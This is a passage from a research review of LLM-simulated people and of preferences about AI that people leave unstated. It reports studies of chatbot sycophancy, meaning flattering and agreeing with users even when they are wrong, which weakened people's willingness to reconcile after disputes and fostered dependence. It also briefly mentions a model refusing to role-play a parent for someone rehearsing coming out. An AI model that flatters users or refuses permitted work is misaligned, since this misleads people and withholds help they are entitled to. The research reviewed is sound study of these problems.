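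Researchers can reduce this effect in people by asking indirectly. In a factorial survey, people judge short stories that differ in one detail, such as a character's nationality, and the researchers calculate how much that detail changes the judgement. Respondents are less likely to guard their answers because nobody asks them about nationality openly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave such stories to people and models, and cautions against assuming that the technique affects models the way it affects people.

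Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, give a model the same personality questionnaire twice, asking it once to answer honestly and once to make a good impression, and measure how much the answers change. They also designed a questionnaire that makes the model choose between statements that sound equally good. Developers could similarly offer simulated students two equally respectable descriptions of what they want. This would keep the model from simply choosing the more virtuous answer, but the results would still depend on how well it represents what students want.

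Some hidden views come out only when a person trusts the interviewer. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers to repeat interviews from their own studies with GPT-4 in place of the participants. One researcher had interviewed an artist who volunteered that taking mushrooms or smoking cannabis gets his creative process going. She doubted she could get a model to produce that answer. She might have succeeded by asking a simulated artist about drugs, but then the idea would have come from her rather than from the participant.

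### Asking for an unusual person

However, a developer can request an unusual person in the prompt, as Elicitron did. The coverage gap shows that rare people seldom appear when a model works from demographics. A model may still be able to portray them on request, and a search for ideas needs only one good portrayal.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) provides some support for this reply. The study used nine models to predict how 1,000 real people would answer questions about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers. For people with strong privacy concerns and moderate experience of AI, describing both traits to four leading models raised the models' accuracy from 34% to 42%. Without the description, the models had assumed an average user.

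The description helped much less with heavy users of AI, the closest group in the study to lead users. Accuracy for them was about 37%, the lowest of any group, whether their privacy concerns were strong or weak. For those with weak concerns, the description added only one percentage point. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated heavy use as a sign of willingness to share data, when experience may have made these people more careful. If so, the models relied on a plausible but wrong stereotype of heavy users.

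The main difficulty with asking a model to simulate a lead user is that the prompt already states what makes the person unusual, and the model fills in what usually goes with it. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study wrote a detailed description of a participant and found that the model "repeated the persona back to me". Suchecki and Florès also found that the detail closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. A simulated camper with arthritis will therefore talk about stiff fingers, which the developer already knew about.

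*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) explains why some experiences are especially hard to recover from text. People who cannot read a bar chart rarely write about what confuses them, partly because they may not know what it is. The same must apply to people who misunderstand what an AI agent is doing.

Adding detail to the request may not help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), richer descriptions tended to make simulated people more alike. Moderate traits may also be harder to simulate than extreme ones. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) simulated students with different degrees of ADHD and found that those with moderate symptoms behaved least consistently. The paper offers only a hypothesis that this holds elsewhere, but if it does, lead users may be hard to simulate, because many are ordinary people with one unusual habit.

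Real interviews can also change what a person is able to say. A researcher who studies accessibility told Kapania and colleagues that her participants rarely volunteered details of their daily lives, and that they came to recognise and describe their needs gradually during the interview. The model immediately produced a tidy account, which she compared to a page from WebMD, a medical information site. Another researcher interviewed drivers, who told stories about particular incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. These tangents sometimes mattered, but the model rarely strayed from the question.

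The researchers had reasons to prefer the human version, since they knew when they were talking to a model and most of them interview people for a living. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one could easily invent a breakdown on a Saturday evening, but the developer would still have to ask drivers whether such things happen.

The same researchers were surprised by how much the model got right. One had studied older people in care homes, and the model mentioned their lack of control over daily routines, as his participants had. Common descriptions of an experience are often accurate, and a developer who knows nothing about care homes would learn something from them. They are least useful for identifying needs that even unusual people have only just begun to notice, which is what lead users are most valuable for.

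The developer also has to know what kind of person to ask for. A car maker worried about skidding might have asked for a simulated racing driver and never thought of an aircraft engineer. Models can help with this because they are trained on text from many fields. A developer could ask one which jobs or hobbies involve a harder version of the problem, then telephone some of the people who do them.

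## What real people want from AI systems but do not say

A simulated panel can find latent preferences about AI only if real people have some. The evidence for such preferences comes from choices that do not match people's words, opinions people form after discussion, and answers to open questions. All of this evidence is easy to misread. Someone whose choices contradict their words may want two things that conflict, and a discussion can create an opinion as well as reveal one people already held.

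### People ask for truth and like agreement

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how a language model should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached 25%.

Yet when people use AI systems, they often like something other than what they say they want. Many language models are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and the others had one that disapproved.

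| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Effect of the agreeable chatbot, in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to reconcile. In the other experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, read a single reply and then wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

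This evidence that people want flattery is weaker than it looks. Each person in the live experiment talked to only one chatbot, so nobody chose between the two. The other chatbot disapproved, and people may simply dislike being told off. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation. One agreed with them, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged them. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants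 to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In a separate study of 228 people, the same researchers asked some participants what support they would want from someone close to them and others what they would want from an AI system. Emotional support mattered much more to those thinking of someone close, by 0.77 standard deviations. So people say they look to AI less than to those close to them for emotional support, but they tend to choose the AI that gives them more of it. However, the two studies had different participants, and nobody in the first study said whether they wanted a chatbot to agree with them.

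### How much agreement is enough

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In this study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They discussed most of these with either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering version. Afterwards they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and the researchers acted on some of these requests, so their answers had consequences.

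People rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and the share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but none of them suggests that people want more flattery than they already get.

The ordinary chatbot was itself more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of decision, which may explain why these results differ from those of Cheng and Ibrahim. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two versions instructed to flatter did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. On a separate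 test of factual questions, in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%.

Together, these studies suggest that people prefer chatbots that agree with them about as much as current ones do over chatbots that agree much less, and that they gain nothing from more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to what users like.

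Tone could explain part of the result. An instruction to put accuracy first may also make a model blunter, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, people's ratings changed little. This is evidence that tone is not the whole explanation, although a warm reply can still be tactless.

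People also sometimes have good reason to prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between AI answers, of the kind developers use in training. The answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average than those they rejected, and the largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement.

### Is the wish for flattery latent?

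If people had an unstated wish for flattery, they would recognise that wish when someone described it to them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people rated chatbots built to flatter 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. But in Cheng's experiments, where researchers did not draw attention to the flattery, participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A person who picks a flattering chatbot because it seems impartial still wants the truth and has misjudged the chatbot.

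Others seem to know what they are getting. Those who chose the agreeable chatbot because it understood them may want both to feel understood and to get good advice, but in this case cared more about feeling understood. These two preferences conflict, and people state both. Among the 1,500 people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 23% asked for qualities such as kindness, patience or support, and one person wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways".

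Researchers could tell people which chatbot has instructions to agree with them, then let them choose again. This would help distinguish people who had misjudged the chatbot, who should switch, from those who wanted to feel understood, who should stay. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing this kind of disclosure but did not do so.

Perhaps people have a latent preference for candour, and would want it if they saw how a chatbot's agreement can harm them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The ordinary chatbot tended to give them examples that fitted their existing guess, and only 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random examples that fitted the real rule. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made answers slightly more accurate on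 tasks with a correct answer, because it supplied useful information along with the flattery. Neither study tested whether people who learned about the possible harm would then give up the agreeable chatbot.

Long use can also change what people want. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used an agreeable chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The agreeable chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

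*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a person, and the researchers gave some of them the option they had not picked. Five minutes of talking to the AI shifted later preferences, even among people who had not chosen it. The experience may have formed the preference, in which case no earlier survey could have found it.

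### Wanting help without knowing why

A smaller mismatch between what people say and what they choose comes closer to a latent preference. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, effort to write, importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people favoured help with emails that took effort, and urgency made no overall difference. But when they ranked the four features afterwards, urgency came first.

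Lai and colleagues overstate this finding when they call it "a complete preference inversion". The 50 people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. The practical difference was small too. A rule based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their 750 choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, about 27 more.

When participants wrote about their choices afterwards in their own words, 66% mentioned urgency and only 32% mentioned effort. Yet they ranked effort nearly level with urgency when it was on a list, and their choices followed it. That is roughly the pattern a latent preference should produce.

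The finding is also modest, since few developers would be surprised that people want help with emails that are hard to write. The emails were imaginary, and nobody tested whether the same people would make the same choices a month later. Still, the finding suggests that people have unstated preferences about AI, and that some are ordinary ones they overlook when they explain themselves.

### Opinions after discussion

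In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. They also survey a second group that only answers the questions, to estimate how much opinion would have changed without the information and discussion. This design can reveal that people want something different once they have thought about it, but it is less able to show whether the discussion uncovered a preference or created one. Like Slovic, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often form preferences in new situations, though they do so by reflecting on broader values they already hold. If so, the preferences a deliberative poll on AI finds would probably be somewhere between latent and constructed.

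Public exercises on AI behaviour have borrowed parts of this design. In the *Global Dialogues*, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, people from a commercial pool of research participants join online discussions lasting 15 to 60 minutes. The organisation ran six in 2025, with more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries. *Democracy and AI*, its review of that year's work, reports that participants strongly preferred AI systems that are transparent, explain themselves and give people some recourse.

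The review presents these results as considered judgements but does not report what participants thought before the discussion. Most of them may already have wanted explanations. If so, the dialogues measured stated preferences across an unusually wide range of countries, which is useful but is not evidence of latent preferences.

Two of the results show why one question is seldom enough. While 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome. This suggests that many people can think an AI system competent and still not want it to overrule anyone. A developer who saw only the first figure might instead conclude that most people would like to hand over power. Both answers can be sincere, and participants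 hid neither, but the limits of the first became clear only when they were asked the second question.

The same organisation also brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to decide what counts as political bias in an AI system. They produced 107 criteria for judging answers, with more than 70% agreement across political groups. Almost anyone will say they want an unbiased assistant, so the exercise was useful because it got people to specify what they meant. Some of those details may have been preferences that participants already held but had not put into words, and others may have been compromises they reached during the exercise.

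For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends the models to behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. Comparing people's views with an existing document is a good way to find mistakes in it, but can easily miss subjects the document leaves out.

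A related exercise came closer to a search for unstated preferences. Participants rated criteria for a good answer, from things the model should strongly avoid to things it should certainly do, and could add criteria in their own words. Only the person who added a criterion saw and rated it, so the exercise did not measure how many others shared these wishes. OpenAI could have run a confirmation test by asking a new sample to rate the same criteria, mixed with some that nobody had suggested.

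### What open questions bring out

Open questions can also reveal disagreement that a fixed list would hide. Nearly everyone would presumably tick a box for truthful AI, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people who ask for truth in their own words mean different things by it. Some want claims with expert sources, some want to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some want facts that others consider unacceptable to mention, so an assistant that satisfies those who want expert sources could easily annoy those who want the unacceptable facts.

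People also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. About 15% raised the subject, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. One person asked for an AI that would "create the illusion that it can empathize", while another found the idea "very creepy". Others set conditions, such as that the AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked". People had been invited to describe how the AI should behave in different contexts, which may have prompted some of these conditions.

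Finding latent preferences requires looking at what these answers leave out. Only 41 of the 1,500 people mentioned privacy, and 30 of them (2% of the sample) clearly wanted more of it. Surely more than 2% would like an assistant to keep their secrets. But their agreement when asked would be weak evidence, as it was with the voters who named the economy only when they heard it on a list. A better test would be to offer people an assistant that is less convenient because it remembers nothing about them.

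Respondents may also have left preferences out because they wrote short answers quickly. The answers averaged about 40 words, in a survey of around 20 questions that people typically finished in 13 minutes, so many respondents probably had more to say. The percentages are rough, because two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which values they contained. The answers also date from before 2025, so most respondents would have had little or no experience of AI agents that act for them.

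Fixed-choice surveys have the opposite weakness, since they can record what Converse called non-attitudes. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Respondents had four options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no "not sure" option.

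Without a "not sure" option, the results cannot distinguish people who felt both enthusiasm and worry from people who had no view. The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. Nearly 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. The wider public probably contains more people without a settled opinion.

### Who the lead users of AI might be

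Heavy AI use is too common to identify lead users. About a quarter of the chatbot users in the British survey used one every day. Frequent use also may not bring self-knowledge. In the email study, how often people used AI did not predict how well they understood their own choices, though with only 50 people, this was a weak test.

A better sign of an unstated want is that someone has tried to fix a problem themselves, as von Hippel's lead users often had. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery and looked for ways around it. Some felt that the settings they tried made the model less intelligent, so they stopped using AI for emotional matters. They want a model that stops flattering them without getting worse at everything else, which is more specific than the wish for truth that general surveys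 record. Not all users who noticed the flattery wanted it gone, and one said they preferred "significant affirmation".

People who depend on AI emotionally have experiences that others may have later, but a general survey reaches few of them. In the British sample, 20% had tried an AI companion (a chatbot that plays a friend or another character), and 7.6% of those used one daily, or about 30 of the 2,002 people surveyed. Milder reliance is much more common. Among regular chatbot users, 31% said they use one for personal or emotional support.

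Positive feedback from users who depend on an AI needs particularly careful interpretation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a higher share of positive ratings than usual to conversations that risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or decisions. The researchers suggest that users might come to regret some of these conversations, but also that people may really want to defer to an AI. An immediate rating cannot distinguish between the two, so an interviewer would have to ask the same people again after they had lived with the results.

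People subject to AI decisions may know things that users do not. Most participants in the Global Dialogues could say that they want an explanation and a way to appeal, but someone who has tried to challenge an automated loan refusal could also say which explanation would have helped and when they gave up. People with speech or language difficulties are likely to discover early what an assistant should do when a user cannot get a request across. One person in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study asked for an AI that would "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs". Most people occasionally have that trouble when they are tired or upset, but few would think to include help with it in a list of principles for AI.

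One example in that study came from someone who had wanted to practise coming out to a transphobic parent. They asked a language model to play the parent, and it refused. Many people might say in a survey that AI should not produce transphobic remarks, and might well also agree that it should help someone rehearse a painful conversation. If so, their preferences conflict, and they may never notice until they hear about a case like this one. Researchers could test this by offering people who had not raised the case a choice between a model that refuses and one that plays the parent.

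## What happens when simulated people are asked about AI

Only a few studies have asked simulated people, or the models behind them, about AI and compared the answers with those of real people. These studies cover general opinions and products that researchers had already designed, so they mostly test stated preferences. They are still relevant because a panel that can't predict what people say about AI when asked is unlikely to predict what they leave out.

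### Predicting a group's answers

The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the online discussions about AI called the Global Dialogues, has designed a test of how well language models predict a group's views on AI. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* explains the test with an example about emotional bonds. A model receives a description of a group, such as women aged 18 to 25 in American cities, and some of the group's past answers. For instance, 70% might find a bond with a pet completely acceptable, and 40% might be neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each possible answer to a question it has not seen, about bonds with AI chatbots. The testers compare these predictions with the real participants' answers.

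Despite the name, the "twin" here is a copy of a group rather than of one person. The announcement does not give a scoring formula, but a common one is:

error = ½ × the sum of |predicted share − real share| over all the answers

Suppose 30% of the group find a bond with a chatbot completely acceptable, 30% somewhat acceptable and 40% unacceptable, and the model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, so the error is 20 points, which means the model assigned a fifth of the group to the wrong answer.

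The testers also check whether a model predicts equally well for different populations, and whether its predictions change when it is given more information about a group. The second check is especially useful for simulated panels. If a model predicts the same answers about chatbots with and without the group's views on pets, its predictions are probably based on prior assumptions about what people think of chatbots.

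There are few results to discuss. Neither the announcement nor the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 contains scores. In the review, the organisation reports that the framework is running on its evaluation platform and promises wider use in 2026. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), the organisation had described the method in a series of public posts instead of a technical paper. The organisation also planned a leaderboard, so scores may have appeared elsewhere.

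Any scores will depend on how well the real participants represent their groups. The announcement's description of the Global Dialogues data as "highly representative" is only partly true. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) rated seven rounds on a scale where 1 is a perfect demographic match. Gender balance scored above 0.97 and the balance of continents about 0.83, but combinations of country, gender and age averaged only 0.34. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because each round had only about 1,000 people from around 60 countries, or 17 per country on average.

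Small groups make the test noisy. If 14 out of 20 young women accept a bond with a chatbot, the true share among women like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. A model that predicted 55% might be right and still get a poor score. The organisation could reduce this problem by testing larger groups, but that would hide some of the differences it wants to measure.

The models' training data may also include the answers. Hundreds of people have used the Global Dialogues data to make games, essays and benchmarks, and models trained later may have learned from them. Testing each model on a Global Dialogues round held after its training would avoid this.

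A model with a high score would be most useful to a developer who already has a list of possible preferences and wants to know which to test first.

### Four product ideas and 51 office workers

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, used simulated people more as a designer would. They work at Adobe and wanted to know whether digital twins could judge AI products that did not exist yet.

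They recruited 51 Americans in jobs such as management, administration and education who worked with documents at least daily. Each person recorded spoken answers to interview questions about their work, their frustrations and their experience of AI. The session was meant to take 90 minutes and produced about 43 minutes of speech on average. Within a day, the same people looked at designs for four AI tools:

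- one that answers questions about several documents at once
- one that highlights important passages and adds notes in the margin
- one that turns documents into interactive audio
- one that spots tasks and carries them out, such as making a board presentation from earnings reports

For each tool, they rated its usefulness, its ease of use and their intention to use it on seven-point scales, and how likely they were to recommend it from 0 to 10. They also answered open questions about how it would fit into their work. Three days later they answered the same questions again, so that Wang and Siu could measure how consistent each person's answers were.

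The twins ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each question, a search program found the most relevant parts of the person's interview. The model wrote a short reflection on those parts and then an answer. For comparison, Wang and Siu also made twins from basic details such as job titles, and asked GPT-4o the same questions without giving it information about anyone.

One measure was the share of ratings that exactly matched the person's own. The other was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many scale points one group's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the other group's spread of ratings.

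| Compared with people's first ratings | Exact matches | Distance between spreads, seven-point scales | Distance between spreads, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people three days later | 44.6% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Twins with interviews | 30.0% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Twins with basic details | 25.9% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o with no information | 25.6% | 1.06 | 1.68 |

The twins predicted individuals' ratings poorly. With no information about a person, GPT-4o gave almost every product a 6 out of 7 on one scale and an 8 out of 10 on the other, which still matched people's ratings about a quarter of the time. Adding the interviews raised the match rate by 4.4 percentage points. People's consistency with their own ratings was 19 points above the match rate with no information, so the interviews closed only 23% of the gap. Wang and Siu found no significant difference between the three versions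 across their measures of individual accuracy.

As a group, the twins did much better. On the seven-point scales, the spread of their ratings matched that of people's first ratings almost as closely as the spread of people's second ratings did. Wang and Siu therefore suggest using twins for early questions, such as which of several concepts looks most promising.

The figures in the table do not support that suggestion by themselves, because they combine all four products. Suppose people gave the audio tool mostly 2s and the highlighting tool mostly 6s, and the twins did the reverse. The combined spreads would be identical, but a developer who trusted the twins would build the wrong product. A developer choosing between products needs to know whether the twins ranked them as people did. The recommendation scores are also less encouraging, because using interviews barely improved on using basic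 details.

People's own answers were also unstable, and after three days they repeated their exact rating less than half the time. Exact agreement is a strict test on a scale with seven or more points, but Wang and Siu describe these preferences as "being constructed on the fly" because nobody had used the products. The answers the twins were meant to predict may therefore have been partly noise.

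### Who refused the audio tool

The most useful result for finding unstated preferences comes from the written answers. Wang and Siu compared what people and twins wrote about the audio tool and found that the main themes were very similar. Both sets of answers included interest in listening to long documents while commuting, concerns about accuracy and privacy, and a desire for the tool to work with existing software.

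But about 30% of the real people rejected the tool outright, compared with one of the 51 twins. One person was "not a big audiobook guy". Another did most of their work at a computer and would not use a tool that ran only on a phone. Some people didn't understand how the tool worked, whereas the twins always seemed to. Nearly all the twins' criticism of the tool was constructive and implied that they would use it after a few improvements.

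These refusals are more striking because, before the study, 40 of the 51 participants had a positive view of AI tools for documents and only two had a negative one. A developer who read only the twins' answers would have learned what to improve about the audio tool, but not that many people who liked other AI tools didn't want this one at all.

The twins also missed details. Some people who asked for accuracy were thinking of mispronounced medical terms or wrong ratios in a financial report, while the twins tended to ask for accuracy and strong security in general. We learn little from a general request for accuracy, but a tool that checks its pronunciation of drug names might meet a need that few people would state.

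Twins are not always cheaper, either. A four-product session with a person cost $12.50, while a twin cost $1.27 per product, or about $5 for all four. But making the twin required a 90-minute interview, which cost $37.50 at the study's rate of pay, so a twin would save money only after judging about six sets of four products. Models have become cheaper since GPT-4o, but most of the cost is the interview.

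### The values a model starts with

In Wang and Siu's study, GPT-4o evaluated all the AI products favourably when it had nobody to imitate. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) examined models' default views about AI more broadly. It gave language models a survey about the values AI systems should respect, without describing a person to imitate. It then compared their answers with those of 607 people chosen to match the American population and 140 people who work on AI.

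The first task was to choose the five most important values from a list of 12. The eight models that the researchers studied most closely chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, the same five that AI practitioners had chosen. The public's top five had included performance, which ranked second, instead of fairness. Fairness appeared in 99% of the models' answers.

This near-unanimity partly reflects how the researchers chose the models. They began with 23 and kept only those that gave the most consistent answers when asked repeatedly.

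Yamani and colleagues conclude that models generally agree more with AI practitioners than with the public. The averages for the eight models suggest a narrower conclusion:

| Task | Average correlation with the public | Average correlation with AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the five most important values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating values for AI in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming | 0.70 | 0.68 |
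| Choosing between conflicting values in those settings | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When the models picked principles from a list, their choices resembled those of AI practitioners. They agreed with both groups of people about equally on questions about particular uses of AI. In the last task this was almost unavoidable, because the two groups largely agreed with each other. A simulated panel might therefore repeat the industry's standard principles less often if a developer asks about a loan application or a music app rather than how AI should behave in general.

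The human answers came from a study published in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Most of the public had never used a chatbot like today's, and their priorities may have changed since. The models tested are also old, and OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are among the newer ones. The gap between the models and the public could now be larger or smaller.

Yamani and colleagues added their own task to test whether models would act on the values they had chosen. The models ranked requirements for four systems, including a glucose monitor for people with diabetes and a program that predicts credit card defaults. Each requirement represented one of six values. The researchers compared each model's rankings with how often it had called each value extremely important.

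The two rankings matched exactly in 17.7% of cases, and matched or came within two places in 78%. Two random rankings of six items would match exactly 17% of the time and come within two places 67% of the time. The models' stated values therefore revealed little about what they would put first in a design.

Safety accounted for the most mismatches. Most of the models had not called it extremely important for marketing or streaming, but they gave it high priority when they ranked requirements. The models were also inconsistent about performance. They had left it out of their top five and usually preferred fairness and privacy when these conflicted with it. But they had rated it highest for particular uses of AI, and they placed it first or second when they ranked requirements for the medical, marketing and streaming systems. That ranking is closer to what the public had said it wanted. People's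 choices don't always match what they say either, but only the models did the final ranking task, so the study cannot show whether people would have changed their answers in the same way.

### When a simulated person repeats the developer's rules

Asking a model to play someone with opinions about AI creates a problem that asking it to play a camper does not, because developers train models on how AI should behave, often using written rules. The models also learn from a lot of public writing about AI ethics.

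Suppose a developer trains its model to say when it is unsure, then uses that model to simulate the school caretaker in Leeds. When asked whether an assistant should admit that it is guessing, the simulated caretaker says yes. He may say so because people like him want that, or because the model has learned that a good assistant admits uncertainty. His answer would be the same either way. The developer would probably find it convincing because it agrees with a rule it already believes in.

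This kind of leakage would make a panel least informative about the rules that developers care about most. The panel's answers could still be right, since developers may have chosen a rule because people want it, but a developer would learn nothing new from hearing its own rule repeated.

The most suggestive evidence comes from *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes a website where language models debate on behalf of their users. Each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and can then join debates and write opinions for them while they are away. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", even though all but one of the agents had substantial notes about their users.

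The researchers measured how alike the opinions were by converting each one into an embedding and averaging the similarity between opinions in the same debate. A higher score means more similar text.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, with the user absent | 0.745 | 766 |
| On another system, probably with more varied models | 0.747 | 107 |
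| After interviewing the user about the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suggest that the agent was expressing the model's own view of the topic instead of the user's, though they do not claim to have proved it.

There are other explanations. People who join a site for AI debates may really have similar views about AI safety. Agents can also read other opinions in a debate, at least when they write proposals for the group, so some may have copied the opening phrase from each other. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic. Still, the difference suggests that a developer who wants a twin's views on AI should interview the real person about AI rather than rely on notes about the rest of their life.

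The digital twins in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues were also more optimistic about technology than real people, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. This is consistent with how the twins at Adobe almost never refused the audio tool. But simulated people also praise web pages and musical genres more than real people do, so they may be more positive in general, not about AI in particular.

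None of these studies isolates the effect of training a model on how AI should behave. They show that models' answers express views about AI and that simulated people are sometimes too similar to each other, but they don't show that those views cause the excess similarity.

### How to check for leakage

Researchers could start by pairing each question about AI with a similar question about a person. For example, they could ask a simulated panel and a group of real people whether an AI assistant should say when it is guessing, then ask both whether a travel agent should. General positivity would affect both answers, but training about AI should mostly affect the first. A simple measure would be:

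extra error about AI = (panel − people, for the assistant) − (panel − people, for the travel agent)

Suppose 90% of the simulated panel want the AI assistant to flag its guesses, compared with 55% of real people. For the travel agent, suppose the figures are 80% and 65%. The panel overestimates support by 35 points for the assistant and 15 points for the travel agent, so the extra error for the assistant is 20 points.

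Those 20 points could instead arise because the model's training data contains less about what people want from assistants than about what they want from travel agents. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. They would write the start of an interview with the caretaker and let the base model continue it. Some developers publish both versions of a model, so the comparison is practical. If the extra error were 5 points in the base model and 20 in the assistant, the further training would probably account for most of the assistant's extra error.

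Base models are an imperfect control because they are harder to keep on topic and their training data includes the same articles about AI ethics, along with many chatbot conversations posted online. A preference that appears only in the finished assistant could still be one that people hold, because further training may make a model better at simulating a described person. The comparison can reveal where an answer came from, but confirming that people agree with it requires asking them.

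Comparing models from different developers is easier, but the results are easy to misread. Agreement between models proves little. The eight models in Yamani and colleagues' study came from several companies and still chose the same five values, and opinions written on outside systems were no more varied than those on Low and colleagues' site. Disagreement is more informative if researchers choose questions where the developers' published rules differ. For example, one company's rules might encourage its model to give opinions on moral questions while another's discourage it. If the simulated users built on each model want what that model's rules require, the rules are probably influencing their answers.

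A simpler precaution is to ask the model each question without describing anyone. If 50 simulated people all give the answer the model gives as itself, the descriptions made no difference. The developer could then give more weight to wishes that conflict with the model's rules, such as a wish for confident answers without warnings. The model may have invented such a wish, but it is less likely to have taken it from its training about good behaviour.

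### The study that is missing

None of the studies reviewed here has used simulated unusual users to suggest unstated preferences about AI and then asked real people to confirm or reject them. Elicitron simulated unusual users, but it studied tents and did not check its findings with real campers. The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework compares models' predictions with real answers about AI, but the questions are fixed in advance.

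Wang and Siu had most of what such a study needs. They interviewed people about their frustrations at work, and the same 51 people came back three days later. Before that second session, the researchers could have asked each person's twin what that person would want from an AI tool but had not mentioned. They could also have added simulated lead users, such as a lawyer who already has AI agents reviewing contracts overnight. They could then have offered the real workers the resulting ideas alongside some that no twin had suggested.

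## How to test whether real people hold a preference that a panel produced

Urban and von Hippel tested their lead users' ideas on ordinary users, but Elicitron did not include this step. To fully test a panel's suggestions about AI, researchers need three separate groups of real people and a list of candidate preferences that can't be changed later.

### A fixed list and three groups

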